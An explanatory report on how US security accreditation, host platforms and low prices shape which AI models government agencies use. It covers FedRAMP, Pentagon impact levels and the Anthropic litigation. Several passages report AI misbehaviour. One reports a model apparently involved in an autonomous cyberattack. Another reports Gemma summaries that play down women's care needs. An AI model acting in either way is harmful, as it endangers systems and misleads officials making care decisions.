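# Security Accreditation, Vendor Lock-in and the Values of AI Models Used by Governments

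## What does it mean for a model's values to enter a government system?

Government departments use large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text, to summarise files, answer staff questions and analyse intelligence. Before a US agency may run one on its own data, the service that delivers the model must pass a set of official security approvals, known together as accreditation, which concern the protection of data. The model also comes with a way of answering that the private company that developed it trained into it, and usually with a list of things the customer may not do with it. People in computer security, procurement and AI ethics have mostly studied separately how far a process for protecting data also decides whose answers and prohibitions a government works with.

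When social workers assess an older person, they write a short description of that person's needs, and care services in the US and the UK already use language models to summarise such notes. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) had four models summarise 617 of these descriptions from a London local authority, along with copies in which only the person's gender was changed. Google's Gemma described men's health problems more directly and played down women's needs more often, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference between the sexes on any measure. Councils allocate care by need, so a manager who read only Gemma's summary might grant a woman fewer hours than a man in the same condition, without being able to tell that the summary had left anything out. The study did not follow any case through to a decision. Both models are small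 and date from 2024, so the finding is a poor guide to current products, but it illustrates how a model's values can enter a government system.

The term "model values" means the stable tendencies trained into a model that determine what it refuses, favours, warns about or leaves out. It covers accidents as well as deliberate choices. Google, for instance, presumably never decided that women's needs should count for less. Refusals are easier to notice than a slight slant in a fluent summary, because an official who meets a refusal knows there is something to complain about. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, the AI company Anthropic's model, and Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's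 mission, as Judge Rita Lin recounted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

### Three layers of a developer's influence

Lin's order came out of a dispute over two limits Anthropic kept on how the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) could use Claude. A month later, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled on a related part of the dispute in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The two courts reached opposite legal results but described the technology in much the same way. Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit counted "three distinct kinds of restrictions" on Claude and Lin counted three layers of protection, by which both meant training, safeguards and a usage policy.

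Training shapes the model itself. Anthropic has disabled Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and it trains Claude to conform to a written constitution. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told the D.C. Circuit that this makes the model follow "a set of normative principles, like balancing helpfulness against harm avoidance". A trained tendency stays with the model even on a classified network that the developer cannot reach, and it takes effect without anyone monitoring the user. It also stays fixed while that version is in use. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once a customer has deployed it, and that changing the model's behaviour means training a replacement. But training is imprecise, and a model may depart from what its trainers intended, or reproduce skewed judgements from its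 training data, as Gemma probably did.

Safeguards are software around the model that detects or blocks some uses while the model runs. On the commercial version of Claude, they can detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, the District Court found that a monitor records a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene, and that Anthropic cannot see the scores. A safeguard can therefore enforce limits on use only if it is installed with the power to block, and in a government system someone other than the developer may decide whether it has that power.

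The usage policy is the part of the contract that lists what a customer may not do with the model. By January 2026 the policy for Pentagon work allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, both of which the commercial terms restricted more tightly. It still prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that select and strike targets without a human decision. Lin called this policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical way to enforce it and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. If an analyst's request broke the policy, Claude would still answer unless its training led it to refuse. Anthropic could object or end the contract only if it learned of the violation.

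Since the layers are separate, a government can win the contract term it wants and still have a model that refuses the work. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) turns this into a legal argument, claiming that Anthropic would have had to create new Claude models willing to take part in lawful mass surveillance and autonomous weapons to give the Pentagon what it wanted. Whether that is true depends on how the existing models respond to requests for such work, and a contract cannot settle that.

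Anthropic had told the court that it has no remote "kill switch". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports Katsas's reply that the company shapes Claude's behaviour through training in each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." Lin's finding about static models and Katsas's point about new versions are both correct, because a developer cannot control the copy a customer is running today but can strongly influence the copy that will replace it. The remaining dispute is whether a customer's own tests would catch an unwelcome change before the new version went into use. Lin noted that cloud providers and the Pentagon evaluate each new Claude model before approving it, and that the government had not explained why this would fail.

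### What accreditation tests

Accreditation has two basic parts for a civilian agency. FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, assesses a cloud service once so that many agencies can reuse the result. An official in each agency then accepts, in writing, the risk of running a particular system that relies on the service. That acceptance is the authorization to operate, or ATO. FedRAMP tells agencies never to issue an ATO for a cloud service alone. An agency that wants staff to question a chatbot about benefit claims would reuse FedRAMP's evidence about the vendor's cloud, document its own part (who can log in, what the system records, which files it can reach) and authorize the whole system. A FedRAMP authorization was recently renamed a "FedRAMP Certification", as the consultancy Elevate Consult explains, but the agency still issues the ATO. The Pentagon adds its own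 grades, called impact levels, including IL5 for sensitive unclassified data and IL6 for secret data.

FedRAMP has three tiers, Low, Moderate and High, which the security vendor JetStream says correspond to the harm that would follow if a system lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability. In the benefits example, confidentiality would be lost if outsiders could read the claims, integrity if someone tampered with them, and availability if the system was down when staff needed it. These criteria don't cover whether the model summarizes a claim fairly. Every security control could work as intended, and the system could still give an official a summary that played down a woman's illness.

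FedRAMP leaves a model's values out of its review by design. The White House's *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program*, the memorandum that reset the programme's direction, says the programme's primary purpose is to help agencies choose cloud products with "appropriate safeguards for the security of the information they process". When FedRAMP (2025) opened a priority lane for AI chat services, it asked for separation of customers' data, proof of demand from agencies, a place on the government's purchasing schedule, readiness to pass the programme's new fast route, FedRAMP 20x, within two months, and business features such as single sign-on. It asked nothing about what the model would refuse or how it would treat a contested subject. Containment AI's *FedRAMP AI Governance Gap*, a vendor's blog post, complains that FedRAMP authorises infrastructure and does not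 govern what the software does when it runs.

Claude's own approvals support the same conclusion. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, granted Claude FedRAMP High and impact levels 4 and 5. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency also cleared Anthropic for classified work. Anthropic's usage policy prohibited mass surveillance and autonomous warfare throughout, and according to the District Court, the Pentagon did not then regard these prohibitions as a security risk. It took the opposite view in March 2026, under separate supply chain laws.

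FedRAMP does leave each agency to judge whether a service is acceptable for its mission, and an official could weigh a model's behaviour at that point. In the evaluations of Claude that Lin described, testers gave the model prompts that mimicked real tasks and compared its answers with those of people and with earlier baselines. Such tests could reveal a refusal or a gross bias, but they are designed to measure fitness for a job, and an evaluator would have to think of looking for a subtler bias to find it. Rickman, for example, found Gemma's bias by running every record twice.

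A developer also does not have to take its model through every approval alone. It can offer the model through a host, which is a cloud company or software contractor whose environment is already approved. US intelligence and defence agencies first got Claude this way in November 2024, through the data-analysis contractor Palantir, as Lin noted in an earlier order that circulates as *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. An agency that uses a host may have its security relationship mainly with a company that had no part in training the model.

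### From approval to lock-in

An approval process that ignores values can still affect which values enter a government system. Suppose ten developers offer models and three have approval. An official then chooses among three sets of trained-in tendencies and three usage policies, even though no reviewer looked at either. This narrowing is close to certain if approvals are scarce. The approved models may also lean in a particular direction, but that is a conjecture. It would require whatever helps a company through approval, such as money, a partnership with a big cloud provider or political connections, to go together with particular values, a link that needs evidence.

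The argument for the importance of accreditation is that it leads to lock-in. Approval is slow and costly, so few vendors hold it, and agencies build their work on those vendors' products. As they do, they accumulate switching costs, which are everything a customer must spend, wait for or give up to change suppliers, such as rewriting prompts, retraining staff and completing new security paperwork. Lock-in occurs when those costs keep a customer with a supplier it would not choose if it were starting afresh. The approved developer's values then persist in the system because removing them means removing the model. The developer also gains bargaining power, since a customer that cannot easily leave can less credibly threaten to do so.

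Any step in this argument may be weak. If one host carries several developers' models, an agency might switch models without leaving the host, so it would be locked in to the host rather than to a developer. A developer may also train a different version for government, and then the values that persist would not be the ones the public knows. Lock-in also varies considerably between agencies. When President Trump ordered the government off Anthropic's products in February 2026, the federal personnel office blocked Claude at once, while the Pentagon gave its own components 180 days. A government also has powers that ordinary customers lack. The Pentagon threatened both to ban Anthropic and to compel its services under the Defense Production Act. The two threats seem inconsistent, but the second makes sense only if the product was hard to do without.

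Four explanations other than accreditation may account for why agencies use a particular model. The first is that the model may be the best available. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" days before he moved to exclude it. In April 2026, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model despite the president's order, according to news reports that the District Court cited. Price may also matter, since a vendor can win a place by charging little or nothing.

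Political favour and contract terms are harder to tell apart, and the two courts disagreed about which of them led to Anthropic losing its place. Lin found that the government was punishing the company for criticising it. Katsas found that the Pentagon excluded Claude because Anthropic refused an any-lawful-use term, a clause that lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, regardless of the developer's own policy. The appeal was still open in November 2026, when the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed a request for rehearing. On either account, Claude lost its place despite having its approvals, which suggests that approval alone does not decide which models stay.

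Approval might still decide which models get in, but this is hard to test because demand can also lead to approval. To enter FedRAMP's priority lane in 2025, a service needed demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers. The first service on the list, and the only one at that point, was OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise. Agencies wanted it before it was approved, so a later count of approved products would show accreditation and popularity rising together even if popularity was the main cause. The more telling cases are those where agencies cannot use a better or cheaper model they want because it lacks approval, or keep an approved one they no longer prefer.

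## What approvals must an AI model pass, and how long do they take?

How long an agency waits for a model depends on which approvals are missing. A civilian agency generally needs a FedRAMP certification and an ATO, and the Pentagon also requires an impact level that matches the data. For classified work, the model's supplier or host needs a facility clearance, an official finding that the government can safely share secrets with that company. Until 2025, a FedRAMP approval or a facility clearance could take more than a year. By late 2026, officials and vendors reported waits of weeks or a few months, although FedRAMP had not yet opened its fast route to services that handle the most sensitive data it covers.

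### The original FedRAMP route

In 2024, a developer that wanted to sell its chatbot to civilian agencies from its own cloud first had to find a sponsor, an agency willing to spend staff time and money on reviewing the product. The search could take months or even years, according to a trade-group executive interviewed for FedScoop's spring 2025 article *Could a FedRAMP rehaul usher in the US government's AI age?* A developer could also lose a potential sponsor. Officials at USAID, the foreign aid agency, had discussed sponsoring OpenAI before the Trump administration effectively closed the agency.

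Once it had a sponsor, the developer documented how its service met several hundred security controls, such as encrypting stored files, limiting administrators' access and repairing known flaws. It then hired an accredited outside assessor to test those controls and write a report. Because the developer paid the assessor, the assessor had a reason to be lenient, but the agency and FedRAMP both read the report, which provided some check. An agency official then decided whether to accept the remaining risk and sign an ATO. Finally, FedRAMP examined the package to make sure other agencies could reuse it.

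Agencies can reuse a security assessment because the FedRAMP Authorization Act, which Congress passed in December 2022, requires them to presume that the assessment in a FedRAMP package is adequate for their own ATOs. If the Treasury sponsored a chatbot and the Department of Agriculture later wanted it too, Agriculture would need to review only its own part of the system, not the vendor's cloud. The draft rules in FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026) bar an agency from adding its own security requirements unless its head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need. That restriction covers only security, so Agriculture could still test whether the chatbot summarised men's and women's files in the same way before adopting it.

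To keep its approval, the vendor must go through continuous monitoring, which means looking for new weaknesses, reporting to its customers and undergoing regular reassessment. Agencies that use the service must check that the vendor does this. FedRAMP also tests every quarter whether vendors respond to its security messages. In its notice on the July 2026 test, the first after a grace period ended, FedRAMP warned that vendors that do not receive and address those messages will lose their certification.

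FedScoop put the cost of the process at hundreds of thousands of dollars, and in some cases millions. FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, said in March 2025 that it was "so expensive and burdensome right now that most companies never consider it". Those remarks describe the older route, and the newer one may cost less. In January 2026 the programme asked for public comment on a proposal about reporting assessment costs, according to its public log (FedRAMP, 2026). A few million dollars can deter a small software company, but it is a minor expense for a developer that raises billions to train its models. For the largest developers, delay was probably the more serious obstacle.

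FedRAMP (2025) described the programme as in crisis in October 2024, when final approval took more than a year and at times nearly two. Only a little over 350 cloud services had completed the process in 13 years. FedRAMP (2025) also reported that a few months earlier, more than 75 services that agencies had already authorized were waiting for FedRAMP's own review. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, complained that some submissions went into "an unknown black box", with no clear indication of who was responsible for advancing them. An Oracle executive said his company kept adding AI services to its commercial cloud, but each one then joined the queue for FedRAMP, so agencies were always choosing from an older range of products than private customers had.

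### The priority lane for AI services

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered agencies their models for $1 for a year. FedScoop's *The government wants to fast-track security reviews for AI companies* noted that neither company yet had FedRAMP approval for a service it ran itself. An agency could therefore buy ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, before it was allowed to use the product with federal data. Because the $1 price lasted only a year, officials had a reason to hurry.

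The General Services Administration (GSA), which also runs FedRAMP, considered a temporary way for other agencies to use ChatGPT Enterprise while the FedRAMP review continued. GSA was working on its own ATO for the product and was open to sharing the ATO letter and supporting evidence with authorizing officials at those agencies, who could rely on GSA's work. Other agencies were already pursuing separate ATOs. FedScoop reported the sharing plan while GSA was still considering it, so the article is evidence that agencies could use this approach, but not of how many did.

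FedRAMP began prioritizing AI chat services for approval on 18 August. An earlier program to speed up AI approvals, created under President Biden, had ended in January 2025 when President Trump revoked the order behind it. In a press release, GSA said that automated checks under FedRAMP 20x had shortened approval "from months to a few weeks". It also reported 124 new approvals so far that fiscal year, compared with an average of fewer than 50 a year over the previous five years. Most of that increase probably came from clearing the backlog on the older route, because 20x was still a small pilot.

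The lane's first product, ChatGPT Enterprise, took much longer than a few weeks. FedRAMP added it on 2 September 2025, and OpenAI planned to complete the Low level by early November. OpenAI (2026) announced approval at the Moderate level on 27 April 2026, nearly eight months after the listing. This does not look like a simple failure, because Moderate is more demanding than Low, a government shutdown disrupted FedRAMP's work from 1 October to 12 November, and the Moderate pilot granted its first approvals only on 6 March 2026, according to FedRAMP (2026). Eight months was still faster than the old norm. But ChatGPT had strong demand from agencies, a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers and extra help from FedRAMP staff, so a product without these advantages could hardly have expected faster approval at the time.

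20x saves time mainly by requiring a different kind of evidence. On the older route, a vendor might write several pages about how it controls administrators' accounts, and an assessor would compare the description with the system. Under 20x, the vendor reports on a set of Key Security Indicators, which measure results. For administrators' accounts, it might supply an automated report from its own systems showing whether every administrator logs in with a second factor. A reviewer can check this report quickly, and the vendor can produce a new one whenever the system changes. In its Moderate pilot, FedRAMP found that reviews went significantly faster when vendors submitted machine-readable evidence and gave reviewers prompt access to it.

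### The 2026 rules

FedRAMP opened 20x to all cloud vendors in June 2026, when it published its Consolidated Rules for 2026. The older route, Rev5, is named after the fifth revision of the federal catalogue of security controls and is closing gradually. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) makes the new rules mandatory for everyone from 1 January 2027 and sets 11 June 2027 as the last day for new Rev5 applications. FedRAMP expects to support the rules until the end of 2028 (*Changelog*, 2026).

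The new rules remove the need for a sponsor. According to Schellman, a firm that assesses cloud vendors, every 20x certification comes directly from FedRAMP, so a vendor can obtain one before any agency has agreed to review its product. An agency that wants the product must still issue its own ATO. FedRAMP switched to the word "certification" to prevent confusion between its approval and the agency's, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). FedRAMP also opened two temporary routes without a sponsor for vendors partway through Rev5, one of them for companies whose sponsor had dropped out.

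Four lettered classes have replaced the levels Low, Moderate and High. The table takes its descriptions from FedRAMP (July 2026) and its counts from *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 3 November 2026).

| Class | Replaces | Full 20x certifications | Pilot 20x certifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | FedRAMP Ready, a preliminary status | 7 | none reported |
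| B | Low | 0 | 12 |
| C | Moderate | 1 | about 14 |
| D | High | 0 | pilot in preparation |

Class A is the easiest class to enter. A vendor can apply with a SOC 2 Type II report, an audit report that many software companies already obtain for commercial customers. Once a federal customer is using the service, the vendor has 12 months to begin moving to Class B or higher. A new AI company could therefore start selling to agencies with an ordinary commercial audit, if an agency official accepted the risk.

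The only full Class C certification went to Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine. FedRAMP's log records the announcement on 2 November 2026, about nine weeks after Class C applications opened on 31 August. That excludes any time Perplexity spent preparing. The certification allows GSA and the Department of Agriculture to use its product. Perplexity was first under the final rules, but ChatGPT had already held a pilot certification at the same level for six months, and Google's Gemini for Government held one at Class B. Nearly 100 more products had begun the process, including some from Anthropic.

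A vendor on the general 20x route needs no sponsor and, unlike one in the priority lane, no evidence that agencies want its product. This makes it easier to separate the effect of approval from that of demand. If agencies ignored most certified models and kept using a few favourites, approval would do little to explain their choices. Outsiders would find this hard to check for now. FedRAMP has acknowledged that it lacks the data to show how widely agencies use the pilot products, and in July 2026 it stopped publishing figures on how often agencies reuse its approvals.

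The fast route also excludes Class D, which is for services whose failure could do severe harm, such as those handling law-enforcement, emergency or health data. FedRAMP proposed requirements for a Class D pilot in October 2026 and hopes to offer the class formally in early 2027. Until then, a developer that wants its own Class D certification has to use Rev5 with a sponsor, because the temporary routes that don't require a sponsor are open only to Classes B and C. The developer can instead offer the model through a host that already has approval.

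### Impact levels and facility clearances

The Pentagon builds on FedRAMP's evidence and adds military requirements. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs many of the Pentagon's networks, reviews a cloud service and gives it a provisional authorization at an impact level (IL). The military office that wants to use the service then issues its own ATO. IL2 is for information cleared for public release and other low-sensitivity unclassified data, such as a recruiting website's contents. IL4 is for controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which the law requires the government to protect, such as medical and personnel records. IL5 is for controlled information that needs stronger protection and for unclassified data from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence and military command. IL6 is for information classified up to secret, and IL7 is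 for more highly restricted data, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). The numbering has gaps because the Pentagon merged IL1 and IL3 into the levels above them.

Unlike an impact level, which applies to a cloud service, a facility clearance applies to a company. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency examines who owns the company, whether foreign interests could influence it, who its senior managers are and how it would protect classified material on its premises. A company cannot apply on its own because a government body or cleared contractor has to sponsor it, normally when the sponsor has classified work for it to do. This is a problem for newcomers, who may need a clearance to learn what the military wants and a contract to get the clearance.

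The counterintelligence agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In June 2025, Claude received FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 approvals, the highest available for unclassified work. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into the Pentagon's work. Defence and intelligence agencies were already using Claude through hosts before June 2025, including Claude Gov from March, so Claude did not have to pass the reviews one after another before agencies could use it.

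Sources appear to conflict over what Claude's June approval covered. Two months later, FedScoop listed Anthropic among the developers that had no FedRAMP approval of their own and still depended to some extent on cloud providers such as Microsoft and Amazon. The June approval most likely applied to Claude running inside a cloud provider's system. That would also explain why Anthropic had products at the start of the 20x process in November 2026, about 17 months after Claude had reached a higher level.

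The wait for classified work appears to have shortened sharply in 2026. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put their AI on its secret and top-secret networks, and its release now lists eight, including OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and the start-up Reflection. Reuters' *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic* (2026) reported that bringing a company onto those networks now took less than three months, down from 18 months or longer. Reuters attributed the new figure to "newer AI entrants". These companies should know how long their own access took, but they may have been unusually easy cases, and they have an interest in a good relationship with the Pentagon. It is also unclear whether the old and new figures cover the same steps, since Anthropic's 18 months, for example, covered only the facility clearance.

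A separate statement about clearances makes the reported improvement more credible. Blake Moore, chief operating officer of the counterintelligence agency, said in September 2026 that some start-ups were getting facility clearances five to six times faster than before (Vincent, 2026, *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances*). At that rate, a wait as long as Anthropic's would fall to three to four months. Moore said the agency now checks people and premises at the same time instead of one after the other, and uses AI to help sort and review cases. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that works with commercial technology firms, also plans to address the sponsorship problem by sponsoring selected companies before they have won a major contract, in exchange for information about their products. It would hold the clearance on each company's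 behalf for more than a year. The counterintelligence agency would still decide whether each company qualified.

If reordering the work can remove most of an 18-month wait, then much of that wait came from how officials organised the reviews, not from the time needed to examine a company properly. According to Reuters, the newer companies said that the Pentagon sped up after its break with Anthropic, when it had a strong reason to find other suppliers. This makes it harder to separate accreditation from politics when explaining which models the government uses. A slow process can keep out a developer that officials would otherwise choose, but officials can also speed up the process if they want a developer badly enough.

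The army is also trying to speed up the approval of ordinary software. Its Project Gatekeeper, which went live on 23 October 2026, is meant to accredit the army's software vendors faster, according to *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026). The army plans to have frontier AI models do part of the security testing. Some developers' models could then help assess software that competes with those developers' own products, and the army would need a way to check the assessments.

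### New models inside approved services

Developers often replace their models, so governments must wait for further approvals after the first one. Anthropic can improve Claude only by training a replacement, and each replacement must pass security tests and evaluations by the cloud provider and the Pentagon before anyone may use it in operations. Pentagon staff may therefore keep using an older model while the tests continue. Lin found that Anthropic does not perform or supervise the evaluation and only responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests.

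FedRAMP certifies a cloud service, and a vendor can add a new model to a certified service without starting again. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached agencies this way. *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reported on 8 July that the Commerce Department had cleared the model for wide release earlier that month, ending a preview limited to about 20 vetted partners. By 4 August, the GPT-5.6 models were available for government work through the certified version of ChatGPT Enterprise, according to *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026). Agencies thus waited no more than about four weeks after the clearance, whereas the service itself had needed nearly eight months.

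The quick arrival of GPT-5.6 also shows how little agencies may learn about a model from the certification of the service that offers it. Kelley noted that one of the new models had been involved in an autonomous cyberattack only weeks earlier. The Commerce Department had tested GPT-5.6 before its general release, and each agency could still evaluate it for its own work. But the certification that let agencies use the service dated from April, before GPT-5.6 was on the market.

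The government version also had fewer features than the commercial one. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, the certified edition of ChatGPT offers only the basic chat mode, and programmers have to send their requests to a separate government address. An agency could therefore have the same model as a private company within a month and still be unable to use it for everything the company could.

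## Why do approvals gather around a few vendors?

In November 2026, the government's price list for AI featured five developers: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Perplexity and xAI. GenAI.mil, the website where Pentagon staff use chat assistants, offered models from only three of them. Agencies have ordinary reasons to ignore most of the many other companies that develop language models, such as weaker performance or being based in China. But the approval system also helps vendors that are already inside it. Approval costs a small vendor nearly as much as a large one, and a model can enter through a cloud service that is already approved. Reviewers also struggle to reject a product that agencies depend on, and a vendor that enters early can win users before its rivals arrive.

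### Fixed costs

A company has to document its security, hire an assessor and watch for new flaws whether it has a hundred government users or a million. In 2016 Matt Goodrich, then FedRAMP's director, published the average amounts four cloud vendors had spent to get through the programme (Federal Times, 2016). Engineering cost $1.1 million, outside assessment $500,000, documentation $400,000, and reviews and required updates $250,000. Continuous monitoring then cost another $1 million a year, which comes to $1,000 per user for a vendor with 1,000 users and $1 per user for a vendor with a million.

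Four vendors are a small sample, and all of them used a route that FedRAMP has since closed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, later collected cost estimates from 13 providers. They had spent an estimated $12.4 million in total, or just under $1 million each on average, with individual figures from $300,000 to $3.7 million, according to Security Boulevard (2024). GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) warned that the true costs were unclear. Providers had calculated them in different ways, partly because the White House budget office had never specified which costs to track, so differences in accounting may explain some of the range.

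The fixed costs of approval do not keep out all small companies, since FedRAMP (2018) counted more than 30% of its providers as small businesses. These costs also cannot explain why one well-funded developer has approval and another does not. They matter more to a company that hopes to sell, say, a small model for reading medical claims to two agencies. That company will probably look for an already approved platform to host its model.

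### Entry through a host

A vendor inherits a security control when its host already performs it. If a company runs its chatbot on Amazon's government cloud, Amazon guards the building and destroys old disks, and the company's assessor can rely on evidence Amazon has already submitted to FedRAMP. The company still has to show how it manages its own staff's accounts and repairs its own code. *Securealities*, a publication from the cloud assessment firm Coalfire, put the share of controls a vendor could inherit at 20 to 30% or more.

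By that estimate, a vendor that only rents approved servers may still do most of the work itself. A model developer can avoid far more of that work by letting the host run the model. Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, offers customers several companies' models, which run on Amazon's machines. An agency's prompt goes to Amazon, Amazon's controls protect it, and the developer need not handle the data. Amazon is then responsible for most of what a security reviewer would check.

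Going through a host can make entry much quicker. Biggs (2026), on a personal website, calculated that GPT-4 took 17 months to reach a government cloud, GPT-4o three months and Claude 4 two months. All three came through hosts, so the improvement reflects hosts getting faster at adding models and not only the advantage of having a host. Companies such as Second Front and Knox offer a similar service to ordinary software makers, who can place their products in an environment the company has already taken through approval.

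An agency that relies on a host chooses from the models that the host has decided to carry. In April 2026, according to a FedRAMP guide on the Precision Federal site, Microsoft's government cloud offered OpenAI's models, while Amazon's offered Claude, Amazon's own Titan and some models from Meta and Mistral. The guide also warned that Microsoft's government catalogue lagged behind its commercial one. An agency whose files were already on Microsoft's cloud would have had ready access to OpenAI's models but might have needed a second cloud to use Claude. The hosts also have a financial interest in which models agencies use. Google and Amazon develop their own, and Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic and Microsoft in OpenAI.

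The choice narrows further as the data become more sensitive. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) lists Claude at FedRAMP High on both Amazon's and Google's clouds, but at IL4 and IL5 it lists only selected models, and only on Amazon's cloud. A Pentagon office that wanted to use Claude on IL5 data through one of these clouds would therefore have had to use Amazon's, with fewer models to choose from.

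Claude reached classified networks through Palantir and Amazon. Intelligence analysts already used Palantir's software to search and connect records, and it ran on Amazon's cloud in an environment that the Pentagon had accredited at IL6. In November 2024 Palantir added Claude to that software, so an analyst could ask Claude to summarise secret reports without leaving a system that officials had already approved. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) notes that Anthropic became the first frontier AI company (a developer of the most advanced models) on the government's classified networks.

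The Palantir route is the clearest case of one company's approval helping another company's model into government. It also suggests that accreditation need not favour developers with particular values. Anthropic got in early because a well-placed contractor wanted its model, and a developer with quite different values could have made the same arrangement.

Developers have since tried to depend less on hosts. Shopifreaks' newsletter item *OpenAI, Google, and Perplexity near direct U.S. government AI hosting deals* (2026) reported that in February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Perplexity were close to approval to run their own services for the government, which would give them more control and let them bypass intermediaries such as Palantir. OpenAI was certified in April. Agencies can now examine its security evidence in its own online portal, which gives OpenAI the advantage of reusable evidence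 that a host used to have.

### Products in use before approval

Microsoft sells a version of Office 365 called GCC High to agencies and contractors that handle sensitive data. FedRAMP authorized it in December 2024, after about five years in which reviewers could not get satisfactory answers about its security. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (Dudley and Burke, 2026), a ProPublica investigation, quotes an internal government report from late 2024 in which reviewers reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". Microsoft had never fully explained how it protected information moving between servers.

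FedRAMP approved the product anyway because it was already deeply embedded across government, according to Slashdot's summary of the investigation. *On Microsoft's Lousy Cloud Security* (Schneier, 2026) quotes ProPublica as saying that the approval came with a kind of "buyer beware" notice to agencies and helped Microsoft expand a government business worth billions of dollars.

Existing use would understandably weigh on reviewers. If FedRAMP had refused approval, agencies would have had to move their email and files elsewhere or keep using a service the government's own programme had rejected. Refusing a new product with the same gaps would have created neither problem, and reviewers could have waited for better documents.

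Microsoft disputes ProPublica's account. In *Built on Trust*, Lorimer (2026), the vice president in charge of Office 365 engineering, called the reporting flawed. He described a multi-year review involving the Justice Department, accredited assessors and FedRAMP, and said, correctly, that FedRAMP authorizations normally include plans for fixing unresolved problems. But he did not address whether agencies' reliance on GCC High had influenced the decision, which is the part of the account that matters most here.

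FedRAMP's answer to this kind of criticism is that each agency accepts the risk for itself. On that view, it was reasonable to approve a product while telling agencies what reviewers could not verify. Eric Mill, a former GSA official who helped write the White House's 2024 memorandum on the programme, disagrees. The same investigation quotes him as saying that the public expects more from FedRAMP than paper-pushing. It also notes that agencies often lack the staff to review products thoroughly themselves. The Justice Department learned only in 2025 that Microsoft relied on engineers based in China. If FedRAMP leaves the judgement to agencies and agencies rely on FedRAMP's approval, a product already in use may never face a reviewer who is both able and willing to reject it.

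Agencies have often used cloud services before approval. GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* surveyed 24 agencies in 2019 and found that 15 did not always go through FedRAMP. One agency used 90 unauthorized services and the other 14 used 157 between them. In 2024, nine agencies still reported to GAO that they used such services.

AI products have followed a similar path. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave its staff ChatGPT a couple of months before it added Claude in December 2025, according to FedScoop's *HHS rolls out Claude departmentwide*. OpenAI announced its FedRAMP approval at the Moderate level the following April. HHS may not have broken any rule, since it could have authorized ChatGPT itself. But FedRAMP was reviewing a product that a large department's staff had already begun to rely on. It is unknown whether that affected the review.

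### Introductory prices

GSA negotiates government-wide discounts through a programme called OneGov. The first AI deals, in 2025, cost agencies a dollar or less. The table combines the opening prices announced by GSA (2025) with those in *Buy SI*, a GSA list updated on 25 November 2026. SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI.

| Developer | Opening price | Price in late November 2026 | Offer ends |
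|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | 50% off usage charges | December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 | 40% off usage charges | January 2029 |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | unchanged | February 2027 |
| xAI | $0.42 per agency | unchanged | March 2027 |
| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | unchanged | March 2027 |

The products spread quickly because of their low prices. By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders, making AI tools available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). OpenAI said it had more than a million users across federal, state and local government.

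GSA credits the AI deals with about $1.4 billion in savings for roughly 3.5 million federal employees, or $400 each. If GSA measured those savings against normal prices, which seems likely, the figure is also a rough measure of the revenue that developers gave up to enter the federal market. A small company could hardly afford to match that, so the low prices may have kept out some competitors that could have won security approval.

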